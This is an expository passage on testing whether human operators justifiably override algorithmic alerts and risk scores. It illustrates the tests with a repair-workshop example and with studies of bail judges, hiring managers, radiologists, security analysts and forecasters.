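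Participants did online tasks for small sums, and a technician with years of practice may judge her own attention better than they did. The results also concern the choice of aids, and someone who undervalues a reminder may still divide her attention sensibly without one. Even so, the results suggest that a manager can't conclude that technicians don't need a tool for tracking alerts just because they turn it down.

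The workshop could run a similar test. Suppose the inattentive operator earns a bonus for each real fault she catches, and a reminder tool would raise the number of alerts she notices from 400 to 800 per 1,000, and the faults she catches from 60 to 120. Raising the bonus by $1 per fault should then make the tool worth about $60 more to her. If she would pay only $10 more, she is underestimating how much she misses, and the manager could reasonably provide the tool anyway. If she would pay the full $60 more but still leaves alerts unread, the manager should look first at how small her bonus is compared with the $5,000 the firm loses when a machine fails.

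## Testing whether overrides were justified

The workshop's informed and misinformed operators both read every alert and override most of them, but only the informed operator is right to do so. To tell them apart, an analyst has to find out what happened, or would have happened, to the machines the operators left alone.

### The outcome test

The simplest method is the outcome test, which compares the event rate among ignored alerts with the action threshold, 8 percent in the workshop. The informed operator ignored 600 alerts, and 15 of those machines (2.5 percent) failed, so on average she was right to ignore them. The inattentive and misinformed operators also ignored 600 alerts each, but each had 90 machines (15 percent) fail, so they should have inspected more.

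The analyst can run the same test on the alerts an operator acted on, where the fault rate should be above the threshold. This helps when the costs are uncertain. The informed operator found faults in 33.75 percent of the machines she inspected, so her decisions make sense for any threshold between 2.5 and 33.75 percent. The other two found faults in 15 percent of the machines they inspected, and the machines they left alone had the same risk. They should have inspected every machine with an alert if the threshold is below 15 percent, and none if it is higher. They could defend their choices only by showing that they had time for just 400 inspections and couldn't tell which machines were most likely to be faulty.

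The inattentive and misinformed operators get identical results, so the analyst still needs a test of attention to tell them apart. The outcome test also needs a lot of data. If an operator has ignored only 40 alerts and one machine has failed, the event rate is again 2.5 percent, but the true risk could be from below 0.1 percent to 13 percent.

### What an average can hide

If the costs are right, failing the outcome test shows that at least some overrides were mistakes, but an operator can pass it and still have made mistaken overrides. Suppose an operator ignored 500 alerts with a 0.6 percent risk of failure and 100 with a 12 percent risk. Three of the safer machines and 12 of the riskier ones fail, so the average failure rate is again 15 in 600, or 2.5 percent. But each of the 100 riskier machines was worth inspecting, and ignoring them cost the firm 100 × ($600 − $400), or $20,000.

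An analyst can look for a group of mistaken overrides by splitting the data by alert type, machine age, shift or the operator's stated reason. The split must use only facts the operator could have known at the time, because sorting machines by whether they later failed would make some justified overrides look like mistakes. It is also best to choose the groups in advance, because an analyst who tries 20 ways of splitting the data may well find an alarming group by chance. For example, 12 failures in 100 machines are compatible with a true risk of 6 percent.

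Comparing operators can reveal mistakes that the records don't. Suppose the workshop distributes alerts at random between two operators. One inspects 400 of her 1,000 machines and finds 135 faults, while the other inspects 500 of hers and finds 147. The extra 100 inspections found 12 more faults, a rate of 12 percent, which suggests that the first operator is stopping too soon. This reasoning assumes that both are equally good at picking machines. If the second operator is worse at it, she may find only 135 faults in 500 inspections, and the first operator will seem right to stop at 400 even if she should have inspected more.

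### When acting hides the outcome

If an operator in the workshop ignores an alert, the machine either fails or keeps running, but if she repairs it, no one can observe what would have happened without the repair. This problem, called selective labels, makes it hard to say whether she would have done better by following the algorithm, because the answer depends partly on machines that she repaired and the algorithm would have left alone. The same problem arises in bail courts, where we can observe whether a defendant commits another offense on release only if the judge releases him.

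Outcomes after an override can also mislead if the operator took some other precaution. A physician who dismisses a drug interaction alert but orders a blood test may catch the problem before it does any harm. The absence of harm wouldn't show that the alert was false, so an analyst should record other precautions as well as whether the operator took the action the alert called for.

One remedy is to calculate bounds by assuming first that none of the hidden cases would have led to the event, and then that all of them would have. Suppose the workshop keeps no record of what its inspections find. For the inattentive operator, the analyst knows of 90 failures among the ignored alerts but doesn't know how many of the 400 machines the operator acted on would have failed. If the operator had left all 1,000 machines alone, between 90 and 490 of them (9 to 49 percent) would have failed. Even the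 lower figure is above the 8 percent threshold, so the alerts are worth acting on if the operator can't tell them apart. For the informed operator, the same method gives 1.5 to 41.5 percent, a range that includes the threshold and so doesn't show whether the failure rate is above or below it.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hiring has the same problem, because a firm never learns how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017), in *Discretion in Hiring*, avoided it by comparing managers with one another. They studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-center work, where the typical worker stayed 99 days. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred. Introducing the test increased how long workers stayed by about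 25 percent, so the test contained useful information.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired an applicant over one with a better rating. They divided the total by the maximum possible with the same applicants and vacancies. Suppose ten green and ten yellow applicants compete for five jobs, and the manager hires four greens and one yellow. She has chosen the yellow applicant over six greens, which counts as six exceptions. Hiring five yellows would have produced 50, so her exception rate is 6 ÷ 50, or 12 percent. The average rate was 22 percent in data covering 445 managers and 91,000 hires after testing began.

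Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner, even compared with managers at the same location. Where the firms also recorded output per hour, they found no sign that these managers had traded longer tenure for higher productivity. If managers overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who did so more often should have made better hires. The managers therefore seem to have often been biased or mistaken, although some of their overrides may have been well informed.

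The main weakness is that the data don't include job offers. If every green applicant turns a manager down and she hires a yellow one, she appears to have overruled the test. Green applicants may be especially likely to refuse when a workplace is unpleasant or other jobs are plentiful, and whoever takes the job may then also leave early. Controls for location and the local labor market reduce this problem but can't eliminate it. A manager who wants to repeat the analysis should record offers as well as hires. A repair shop should likewise record repairs the technician ordered but couldn't get done.

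### Judges who overrule a risk score

Courts often assign cases to judges almost at random, which makes comparisons between judges more reliable. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm scored the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 54 percent of its recommendations to detain and 12 percent of its recommendations to release.

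A judge might override the algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers, or because she disagrees with it about who is risky. Angelova and colleagues isolated the disagreement by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does will match its misconduct rate, however lenient she is. The comparison also needs no action threshold, so the researchers didn't have to weigh the harm of detention against the harm of misconduct.

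They still faced the problem of selective labels, because judges had detained some of the people the algorithm would have released. Using only the people whom judges released would have made the algorithm look better than it was, because judges had already removed some of the riskiest. An invented example shows how they used the random assignment to get around this. Suppose we want the misconduct rate among the 80 percent of defendants with the lowest scores. When judges released 70, 80 and 90 percent of this group, 10, 12 and 14 percent of those released committed misconduct. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone in the group gives 16 percent. If another judge releases 80 percent of all her defendants and 18 percent of them commit misconduct, she does two percentage points worse than the algorithm would.

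Judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm at their own release rate, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges made overrides that were no better than random. Without the random assignment, the conclusion would have been far weaker, because simple best-case and worst-case bounds put the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm anywhere between 0 and 98 percent.

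The same comparison would work in the workshop if the software stored the score behind each alert. Suppose the 400 alerts with the highest scores contained 100 real faults. The informed operator, who found 135 faults in 400 inspections, would do better than the algorithm. The inattentive and misinformed operators, who found 60 each, would do no better than random selection.

Angelova and colleagues also tested whether the better judges had useful private information. They built a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions from the data available to the original algorithm, which gave them a statistical copy of the judges without their private information. The better judges outperformed their copy, which suggests that the information they added was valuable. The other judges did worse than their copy, so they seem mostly to have added noise. For example, they gave too much weight to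 out-of-state addresses. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, with no detectable change in misconduct rates.

In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Private information is therefore not always a good reason for an override. A technician may know that a truck's sensor is faulty, which could justify overriding its alert. She may also know that a different truck broke down on the same road last week, but that is weak evidence about this truck.

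The method relies on the extrapolation, but the line usually didn't have to extend far because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. It also assumes that judges care only about misconduct, as the law requires. The results were similar for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests separately, which makes differences in priorities a less likely explanation. Estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the best 10 percent reliably. An employer that wants to give discretion only to its best operators may face the same difficulty.

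### Randomizing who sees the score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomized whether the judge saw the algorithm's output. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports interim results for 1,891 cases. In half of the cases, the judge received risk scores and a recommendation either to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no upfront payment, or to set cash bail.

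Seeing the recommendation changed judges' decisions only a little. Their decisions matched it in about 70 percent of cases when they couldn't see it and 76 percent when they could. They set cash bail about equally often either way.

The experiment can also show whether the scores reduced errors, even though nobody can observe needless cash bail directly. Random assignment makes the share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond about the same in both groups. Each of these people either gets a signature bond, which researchers can observe, or faces cash bail needlessly. So if a larger share of them gets signature bonds in one group, a smaller share faces needless bail there.

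With the scores, 53.1 percent of arrestees got a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 52.4 percent without them. Needless bail therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points. Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell from 22.4 to 21.3 percent of cases. Together these improvements come to less than two points, which chance could easily produce. Imai and colleagues conclude that the scores did not improve judges' decisions.

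Imai and colleagues could only put bounds on how the algorithm alone would have compared with the judges. In the group without scores, the judge set cash bail for 89 people (9.4 percent) for whom the algorithm would have recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows how many of them would have committed a crime on a signature bond, so the algorithm's rate of bad releases in this group could lie anywhere in a range 9.4 percentage points wide. Imai and colleagues still conclude that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judges, especially if needless bail is treated as a serious error.

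Judges in Dane County who saw the recommendation overrode 48 percent of those for cash bail and 11 percent of those for a signature bond. These rates are close to those in the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges did worse than the algorithm. The two places used different algorithms, and one may have been better, but the studies also made different comparisons. The Dane County algorithm recommended cash bail for 35 percent of the people whose judges saw its output, while the judges set it for 26 percent. This severity may explain part of the algorithm's poor result. In the mid-Atlantic study, Angelova and colleagues removed such differences by holding the release rate fixed. An algorithm can rank people well but have a badly chosen threshold, and then even an operator with no private information would be right to override some of its recommendations.

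### When the score is wrong

Software errors occasionally provide a natural test of whether operators can recognize bad advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied screeners at a child-maltreatment hotline who used an algorithm's risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A software fault sometimes caused the screeners to see a wrong score, and they were less likely to follow the algorithm in those cases.

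A screener who overrides out of habit, or who dislikes algorithms in general, would override correct and incorrect scores at similar rates. To override incorrect scores more often than correct ones, she needs some information about the family besides the score. That information need not be private, since she may have read the same records the algorithm should have used. A higher override rate for incorrect scores also doesn't show that her decisions were good overall, because she may catch a large error in the score and still misjudge the cases where it is correct.

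Recordings of people discussing a score can add detail that override rates lack. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analyzed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. This may be sensible, because such a score often adds little to what a caseworker already expected. But it would be a mistake if the threshold for an investigation lay within that range, because small differences in risk matter most near the threshold.

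### Expert review

When harm is rare or slow to appear, researchers often ask experts whether an override was appropriate. In the studies of medication alerts that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from under a third to 100%.

Such figures reflect the quality of the alerts as well as the clinicians' judgment. The study of alerts for 20 frequently overridden medications found that only 7.3 percent of the alerts were clinically relevant, so a physician who dismissed every alert unread would have been right about 93 percent of the time. Similarly, the workshop's inattentive operator ignored 600 alerts without reading them, and 510 of those were false. A reviewer who knew which machines were faulty would therefore approve 85 percent of her "overrides".

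It is therefore better to have experts review a mix of accepted and overridden alerts without telling them which are which. In the workshop, they would find that 97.5 percent of the alerts the informed operator ignored were false, compared with 66 percent of those she acted on. For the inattentive and misinformed operators, both figures would be 85 percent, which would show that they were not picking out the real alerts.

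Reviewers should judge an override without knowing whether the patient came to harm, because a reasonable decision can look careless after a bad outcome. They also need to know what the clinician knew. If a patient told her he had taken the same two drugs together for years and she didn't write it down, a reviewer who sees only the chart may call a well-informed override inappropriate. Interviewing the clinician soon after the override would help, though she may invent a reason for a decision she made without thinking.

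### Alerts with a harmless local explanation

In computer security, analysts often override whole classes of alert. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites 2023 figures in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, couldn't deal with 67 percent of them and reported that 83 percent were false. It also cites Alahmadi and colleagues (2022) to support the claim that analysts rationally learn to ignore classes of alert explained by harmless local behaviour.

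A company's nightly backup may copy thousands of files and set off a data-theft alert every time. An analyst who knows about the backup can close these alerts within seconds. Conklin and colleagues describe a similar situation on submarines, where some security alerts are caused by the installation itself and never clear. A sailor may learn which types of alert are almost always harmless and close or ignore them.

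Knowing that the backup sets off data-theft alerts is useful private information, but it justifies an override only if the backup caused the alert being closed. A careful analyst checks that the files came from the backup server at the usual hour. An analyst who knows only that the backup sets off these alerts will also close one when an intruder copies files from another machine. To tell the two apart, an investigator can compare how an analyst handles alerts that fit the backup explanation with how she handles data-theft alerts that don't.

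The outcome test works less well here than for machines, because an intrusion may go unnoticed for months after an analyst ignores the alert. Investigators can address this by checking a random sample of the alerts that analysts closed. If they check 200 and find no intrusion, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent. If investigating an alert costs $50 and an intrusion costs $500,000, the action threshold is only 0.01 percent, and investigators would have to check about 30,000 alerts and find no intrusion to be reasonably confident that the rate was below it. When intrusions are this rare and expensive, simulated attacks are a more practical test of whether analysts notice the exceptions.

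### Overriding to look skilled

An operator may also override an alert she believes, because following it would make her look unskilled. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) shows how this can happen without any false beliefs, using a model in which a worker makes a forecast with the help of an algorithm. A skilled worker is more accurate than the algorithm, and an unskilled one is less accurate. The worker knows whether she is skilled, but her manager doesn't, and she wants the manager to think she is.

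The firm would like only skilled workers to override the algorithm. But if only they did, an override would prove that a worker was skilled, and unskilled workers would start overriding too in order to look skilled. In equilibrium, unskilled workers sometimes override the algorithm although they know it is more likely to be right. Suppose unskilled workers are right 60 percent of the time, the algorithm 75 percent and skilled workers 90 percent, and both types of worker are equally common. The model then implies that an unskilled worker overrides the algorithm in about two-thirds of the cases where they disagree, which lowers her accuracy to 65 percent, from the 75 percent she would achieve by always following the algorithm.

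Poor outcomes after overrides do not prove misunderstanding. Weitzner suggests that reputation may explain part of the bail judges' results, along with simple mistakes.

Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested the effect of reputation directly by hiring 450 freelancers to sort blurred images into categories. After choosing a category, each worker saw an AI's answer and could switch to it. The workers knew that the AI was right 85 percent of the time and that a recruitment specialist's ratings would help decide who got more work at double the pay. The specialist saw only the final accuracy of some workers, but for others also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

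Workers switched in 30.5 percent of cases when their switching was private and 26.2 percent when the specialist could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1 percent when switching was private to 76.4 percent when it was visible. Those whose switching was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first choice, but were no more accurate, and they didn't become better at choosing when to switch. All of them knew that the specialist had been told to consider only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same kind of AI help.

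Almog explains this with a threshold. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever she is less than 85 percent sure of her own. If she expects switching to hurt her rating as much as a 10-percentage-point drop in accuracy would, she will switch only when she is less than 75 percent sure. When she is 80 percent sure, she will keep her own answer if someone is watching and switch if nobody is. In both situations she knows that the AI is more likely to be right, so teaching her about its accuracy won't help.

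Her concern may also be realistic. In a later job, Almog asked some of the same workers to rate one another, and paid them partly based on the accuracy of the person they were matched with. They still penalized three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer. Reassuring the specialist about the workers' track record, and telling the workers that the specialist had been reassured, did not remove the effect on the workers' behaviour.

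A manager can test whether operators override alerts for the sake of their reputation or because they have private information by changing who sees the overrides. A technician who knows that a sensor is faulty has the same reason to override the alert whether or not anyone is watching. In the workshop, the manager could randomly choose weeks in which her reports show the faults each operator catches and the resulting costs, but not who followed the algorithm. If overrides and costs both fall in those weeks, operators were probably making some of their overrides for the sake of their reputation.

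### Avoiding blame

Concern about blame can also push operators the other way, towards following an algorithm they doubt. If an operator overrides an alert and the machine then fails, others can see that she dismissed a warning, whereas if she follows the alert and finds nothing, she can blame the software. The same incentive can make her do too little when the algorithm recommends no action. Harris and Yellen thought the technicians might use the absence of an alert as "cover" in this way.

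Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated this incentive from the information in a score. Judges in Kentucky already had access to a risk score when they set bail. In June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants with low or moderate scores, without changing how it calculated the scores. Decisions not to require money bail then rose by about 50 percent for these defendants, relative to those with high scores. If judges cared only about the predicted risk, the recommendation should have made no difference.

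Part of the increase could have come from judges starting to use the scores, because the new policy also required them to consider the scores, which some had probably ignored. Albright estimated how often judges had used the scores before the policy by looking at the boundary between low and moderate scores, where the risk label changed but the recommendation didn't. They seem to have used them in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the rest, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Judges could easily tell without a score that people facing minor charges with no risk factors were low-risk, yet lenient decisions for this group also rose by about 15 percentage points.

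Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces a judge's liability, because its designers share the blame if a defendant commits a crime after release. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess) models the recommendation as a default that is hard to depart from. A judge might then follow it because overriding it takes more courage or justification, even if following it doesn't protect her from blame.

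An operator who fears blame for missing a fault and one who has good private information will both pass the outcome test, because few of the machines they ignore will fail. They can be told apart by how often their inspections find faults. The operator who fears blame will act on alerts she thinks are probably not worth acting on, so her inspections will find few faults. The operator with good private information will find faults in a large share of the machines she inspects.

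The manager can test whether fear of blame affects overrides by showing the risk score in every alert but adding "inspect this machine" to only a random half of them. She could also promise in writing not to discipline any operator for a failure after an override if the operator recorded a reason at the time. If overrides increase and the additional machines left alone fail less than 8 percent of the time, the operators had been inspecting needlessly to protect themselves. If those machines fail more often than that, fear of blame had been preventing costly mistakes, and the manager should withdraw the promise or first correct whatever led the operators to misjudge those machines.

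## Finding out what operators believe about the algorithm

An operator who reads her alerts, overrides ones she should follow and isn't protecting her reputation is probably acting on a false belief. In the workshop, this is the misinformed operator, who thinks an alert matters only when her gauge is high. A manager who has ruled out the other explanations still has to find out which belief is false. Telling the misinformed operator that the algorithm is accurate wouldn't help, because she already thinks so.

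An operator's mental model of an algorithm has five parts, and she can be right about four of them and still respond badly.

### A question for each belief

The table lists the five beliefs, with a question that would reveal each one in the workshop.

| Belief | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| What data the algorithm uses | Which of these ten facts about a machine could change whether you get an alert? | Only the facts in the algorithm's data |
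| What it predicts | A machine sets off an alert and is still running, but an inspection finds a fault. Was the alert right? | Yes, because it predicts faults, not breakdowns |
| How accurate it is, and where | Of 100 alerts, how many are real? How many if your gauge is high? | 15 in both cases |
| When it fires | Here are a machine's readings. Did they set off an alert? | Yes, if the score passed the threshold |
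| What silence means | Of 1,000 machines without an alert, how many have a fault? | Two or three |

A misunderstanding of what an alert predicts can look like a mistake about its accuracy. Suppose an alert predicts a fault within 90 days, but a technician thinks it predicts a breakdown this week. She will count most correct alerts as false and report low accuracy. If the analyst asked only about accuracy and then showed her the algorithm's track record, she would think the record was wrong. The analyst should therefore ask what the alert predicts before asking how accurate it is.

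The other beliefs also affect how operators respond. A technician who assumes that the algorithm uses the repair notes won't adjust her response to an alert for what she has read in them, because she thinks the algorithm has already accounted for it. One who thinks an alert means a fault is more likely than not will lose patience when only 15 percent of alerts are real. One who takes the absence of an alert to mean that a machine is fine won't consider that its sensor may have stopped sending data.

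Paying operators for accurate answers gives them a reason to think about their answers. Under a quadratic scoring rule, an operator who reports a probability r that an alert is real scores 1 − (1 − r)² if it is real and 1 − r² if it isn't. If she believes the probability is 15 percent, her expected score is 0.8725 if she reports 15 percent, 0.85 if she reports zero and 0.75 if she reports 50 percent, so she does best by reporting what she believes. In a variant called the binarized scoring rule, the score is her chance of winning a fixed prize, so even if she dislikes risk, she has no reason to misreport her belief.

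The reward for precision is small. With a $6 prize, reporting 15 percent instead of zero is worth less than 14 cents. Explaining the formula can also backfire. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, used the binarized rule but initially told participants only that honest reports gave them the best chance of the prize, because earlier research had found that detailed explanations can make reports less truthful. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces a message, in this case an AI.)

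Operators may find some beliefs easier to demonstrate than to describe. To learn when an operator thinks the algorithm fires, an analyst can show her the readings from 20 past cases and ask which ones set off an alert. Half of the cases should be ones that did. If the analyst drew them at random, someone who always answered "no" would be right 95 percent of the time, because only 1,000 of the workshop's 20,000 machine-weeks had an alert. The analyst can then change a single reading and ask again to learn whether the operator thinks the algorithm uses it.

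The misinformed operator might do well at this task, since she knows when alerts sound and is wrong only about which ones are real. To expose her mistake, the analyst can give her past alerts, with everything she could have known at the time, and ask her to mark the false ones. She marks those with a low gauge reading, but they were false no more often than the rest.

The informed operator would do much better, but that wouldn't prove that she understands the algorithm, because she could pick out the false alerts by diagnosing the machines herself. A better test of her understanding is to ask her which types of machine the algorithm gets wrong most often and compare her answer with the records.

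An analyst should also ask operators how accurate they think they are without help, since overconfidence was the larger problem in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky. Participants also put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, so operators' accuracy when working alone may overstate the accuracy of their own judgments when they work with an AI.

### When the alert repeats what the operator knows

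What an operator believes about the algorithm's inputs deserves the most care, because it determines how she should combine an alert with her own reading of the machine. Consider a second workshop, where the algorithm uses the same temperature gauge that the operator watches, along with other data. The workshop's records cover 18,160 machines.

| Gauge | Faulty machines | With an alert | Healthy machines | With an alert |
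|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 80 (80%) | 900 | 360 (40%) |
| Low | 60 | 12 (20%) | 17,100 | 1,710 (10%) |
| All | 160 | 92 (57.5%) | 18,000 | 2,070 (11.5%) |

Across all the machines, a faulty one is five times as likely to set off an alert as a healthy one. Among machines with a high temperature reading, it is only twice as likely, and the same is true among machines with a low reading. The alert is weaker evidence of a fault once the operator knows the reading, because a high temperature is part of what sets it off.

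Suppose she sees a high reading. One in ten such machines is faulty, so the odds of a fault are 1 to 9. Then an alert sounds. She should multiply the odds by 2, the ratio for machines with a high reading:

1/9 × 2 = 2/9, which is a risk of 18 percent

The table confirms this, since 80 of the 440 machines with both a high reading and an alert are faulty. An operator who thinks the algorithm works from separate data will multiply the odds by 5 instead. She gets odds of 5 to 9, or a risk of 36 percent, because she has counted the high temperature twice. Another operator knows that the algorithm uses her gauge and believes that the alert adds nothing to her own reading, so she dismisses it and keeps her estimate at 10 percent.

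Which mistake is worse depends on the action threshold, the probability of failure above which an inspection saves money. If an inspection costs $750 and prevents a $5,000 failure, the threshold is 15 percent. Inspecting all 440 machines then costs $330,000 and prevents $400,000 in failures. The operator who double counts inspects them, though for the wrong reason, while the one who dismisses the alerts loses the firm $70,000. If an inspection costs $1,250, the threshold is 25 percent, and inspecting all the machines costs $550,000. The operator who double counts then loses the firm $150,000, and the one who dismisses the alerts avoids that loss by luck.

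With the first workshop's threshold of 8 percent, both of them would inspect all of these machines, and so would an operator who judged the risk correctly. The analyst could not tell from their decisions which of them understood the algorithm, and would have to ask.

Two questions are enough to identify either mistake. Of 100 machines with a high reading, how many are faulty? Of 100 machines with both a high reading and an alert, how many are faulty? The correct answers are 10 and 18. Answers of 10 and 36 suggest double counting, and answers of 10 and 10 suggest dismissal. Both questions are needed because an operator who answers 36 to the second may have allowed for the overlap correctly but started from the false belief that 22 percent of machines with a high reading are faulty.

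Economists call this kind of double counting correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who receive an AI's recommendation and may combine it imperfectly with their own information. One of the two main forces in the model is how much the AI's information adds to what the person already knows. In the second workshop, an alert adds much less than its impressive record suggests when the operator has already read the gauge.

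### Radiologists and an AI that see the same X-ray

Real operators make this mistake too. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the combined assessments of five experienced chest radiologists.

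The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the participating radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The probabilities they reported moved towards the AI's predictions, so they had not ignored it. Seeing the predictions improved their diagnoses when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. It also improved the diagnoses of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were confident. The clinical history did improve their diagnoses, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

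To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues needed to know what each radiologist should have believed after seeing the AI's prediction. Researchers can calculate this in laboratory experiments with colored balls because they choose the odds, but nobody controls what a radiologist notices in an X-ray.

In the first step, radiologists assessed the same patient both with and without the AI. One version of the experiment left at least two weeks between the assessments so that participants would not remember their earlier answer. The assessment without the AI measured the radiologist's own reading.

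They used the assessments made without the AI to estimate how likely a condition was for each combination of a radiologist's reading and an AI prediction. This is like counting the faults among machines with both a high gauge reading and an alert, instead of combining separate figures for the reading and the alert. They used gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method, to avoid assuming a particular formula for the relationship.

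They then compared these estimates with what radiologists reported when they did see the AI, using a rule from the economist David Grether. In its simplest form, the rule is:

log of final odds = a × log of the AI's ratio + b × log of own odds

The AI's ratio is the number by which its prediction should multiply the odds, like the 2 in the second workshop. For a person who follows Bayes' rule, a and b equal 1. If a is smaller than b, she gives the AI too little weight relative to her own information, which the researchers call automation neglect. If a is larger than b, she shows automation bias. The researchers also tested whether radiologists used a ratio that ignored the overlap, like the 5.

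In the model that fit best, the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight (automation neglect) and treated them as independent of their own reading of the same image.

These two mistakes can cancel out. In the second workshop, an operator who ignores the overlap but gives the alert a weight of 0.43 multiplies her odds by 5 to the power of 0.43, or about 2, and arrives at the correct 18 percent. But on a machine where the alert comes from data she hasn't seen, she should multiply by 5, and the same habit leaves her at 18 percent when the risk is 36 percent. An analyst who tested her only on machines with the overlap would conclude that she understood the algorithm.

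The mistakes also differ in how much harm they can do. An operator whose only mistake is giving the alert too little weight ends up between her own 10 percent and the correct 18 percent, so she makes either the correct decision or the one she would have made without the alert. Double counting can take her past 18 percent and lead her to a worse decision than she would have made alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove this in general, so underweighting alone can't explain the harm they found among the radiologists.

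They don't claim to know whether false beliefs caused the errors. A radiologist may think that the AI used the patient's lab results, or she may know that it used only the image and still combine its prediction with the lab results badly. The estimated weights would be the same in either case. Asking her what data the AI used would help to distinguish the two cases, and it would take far less time than the experiment.

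### Giving every prediction the same weight

A person may also average her own prediction with the algorithm's using the same weight every time, without considering whether she has information the algorithm lacks in a particular case. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this naïve advice-weighting.

Say an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 units of each of two products. The buyer knows that a competitor has stopped selling the first product, a fact missing from the algorithm's data, and correctly expects to sell 200. She has no extra information about the second and would guess 60, but the algorithm's 100 is correct. If she gives the algorithm's prediction and her own equal weight both times, she predicts 150 and 80. She has followed the algorithm too closely on the first product, where she had valuable information,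 and not closely enough on the second.

Her average weight of advice is one half, which is also the average of the two correct weights, zero and one, so an analyst who looked only at the average would find nothing wrong.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested for this in an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They found the bias, which increased prediction errors by 20 to 61 percent. In a second experiment, showing participants which features the algorithm used reduced errors by 25 percent, even when the algorithm was otherwise a black box. This suggests at least part of the problem was a gap in participants' mental models. They didn't know what information the algorithm used, so they couldn't tell when they had information it lacked.

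To check an operator for the same habit, an analyst can give her an extra fact in half the cases, such as that a sensor is faulty, and tell her that the algorithm doesn't have it. If she follows the algorithm equally closely in both halves, she isn't using the fact as she should.

### When facts about accuracy change behaviour

Correcting people's beliefs about an algorithm's accuracy doesn't always change how they use it. In an experiment by Kovach and colleagues, 377 people in the United States looked at 160 photographs of faces. For each, they estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw a message with an AI's prediction of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could then revise their estimate. Half learned nothing about the AI. The others learned that it was right about 76 percent of the time, and each message reminded them how often it was right about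 people over 21 (83 percent) and under 21 (70 percent).

At the end, everyone estimated the AI's accuracy.

| Accuracy of the AI | Actual | Estimate without information | Estimate with information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 76% | 67% | 68% |
| When it answered "over 21" | 73% | 65% | 71% |
| When it answered "under 21" | 80% | 58% | 62% |

Only one difference is statistically clear, the increase for "over 21". Even in that case, the information hardly affected how people revised their estimates, and their final answers were no more accurate.

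The figures some participants received may have been part of the problem. They were hit rates, which show how often the AI correctly identified people in each age group, but someone who has just read a message needs its predictive value, the probability that the message is correct. The AI correctly identified people over 21 more often, but its "under 21" messages were more reliable. Participants believed the "over 21" messages were more reliable, as they would if they had confused the two rates. This can't be the whole explanation, because the group without the figures made the same mistake.

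Participants didn't revise their estimates as Bayes' rule suggests. They left their estimates unchanged 79 percent of the time, mostly when the AI agreed with them, but made large changes when it contradicted a confident estimate. Those who had put the probability that someone was over 21 at 10 percent or less averaged 2.5 percent before an "over 21" message and 32 percent after it. If the AI's errors were independent of theirs, Bayes' rule would have raised even a 10 percent estimate to only 23 percent. It would have raised a 45 percent estimate to about 69 percent, yet participants just below 50 percent moved up by only about 8 points. The large changes may have been partly sensible, since a person who is almost certain about a stranger's age is probably too confident.

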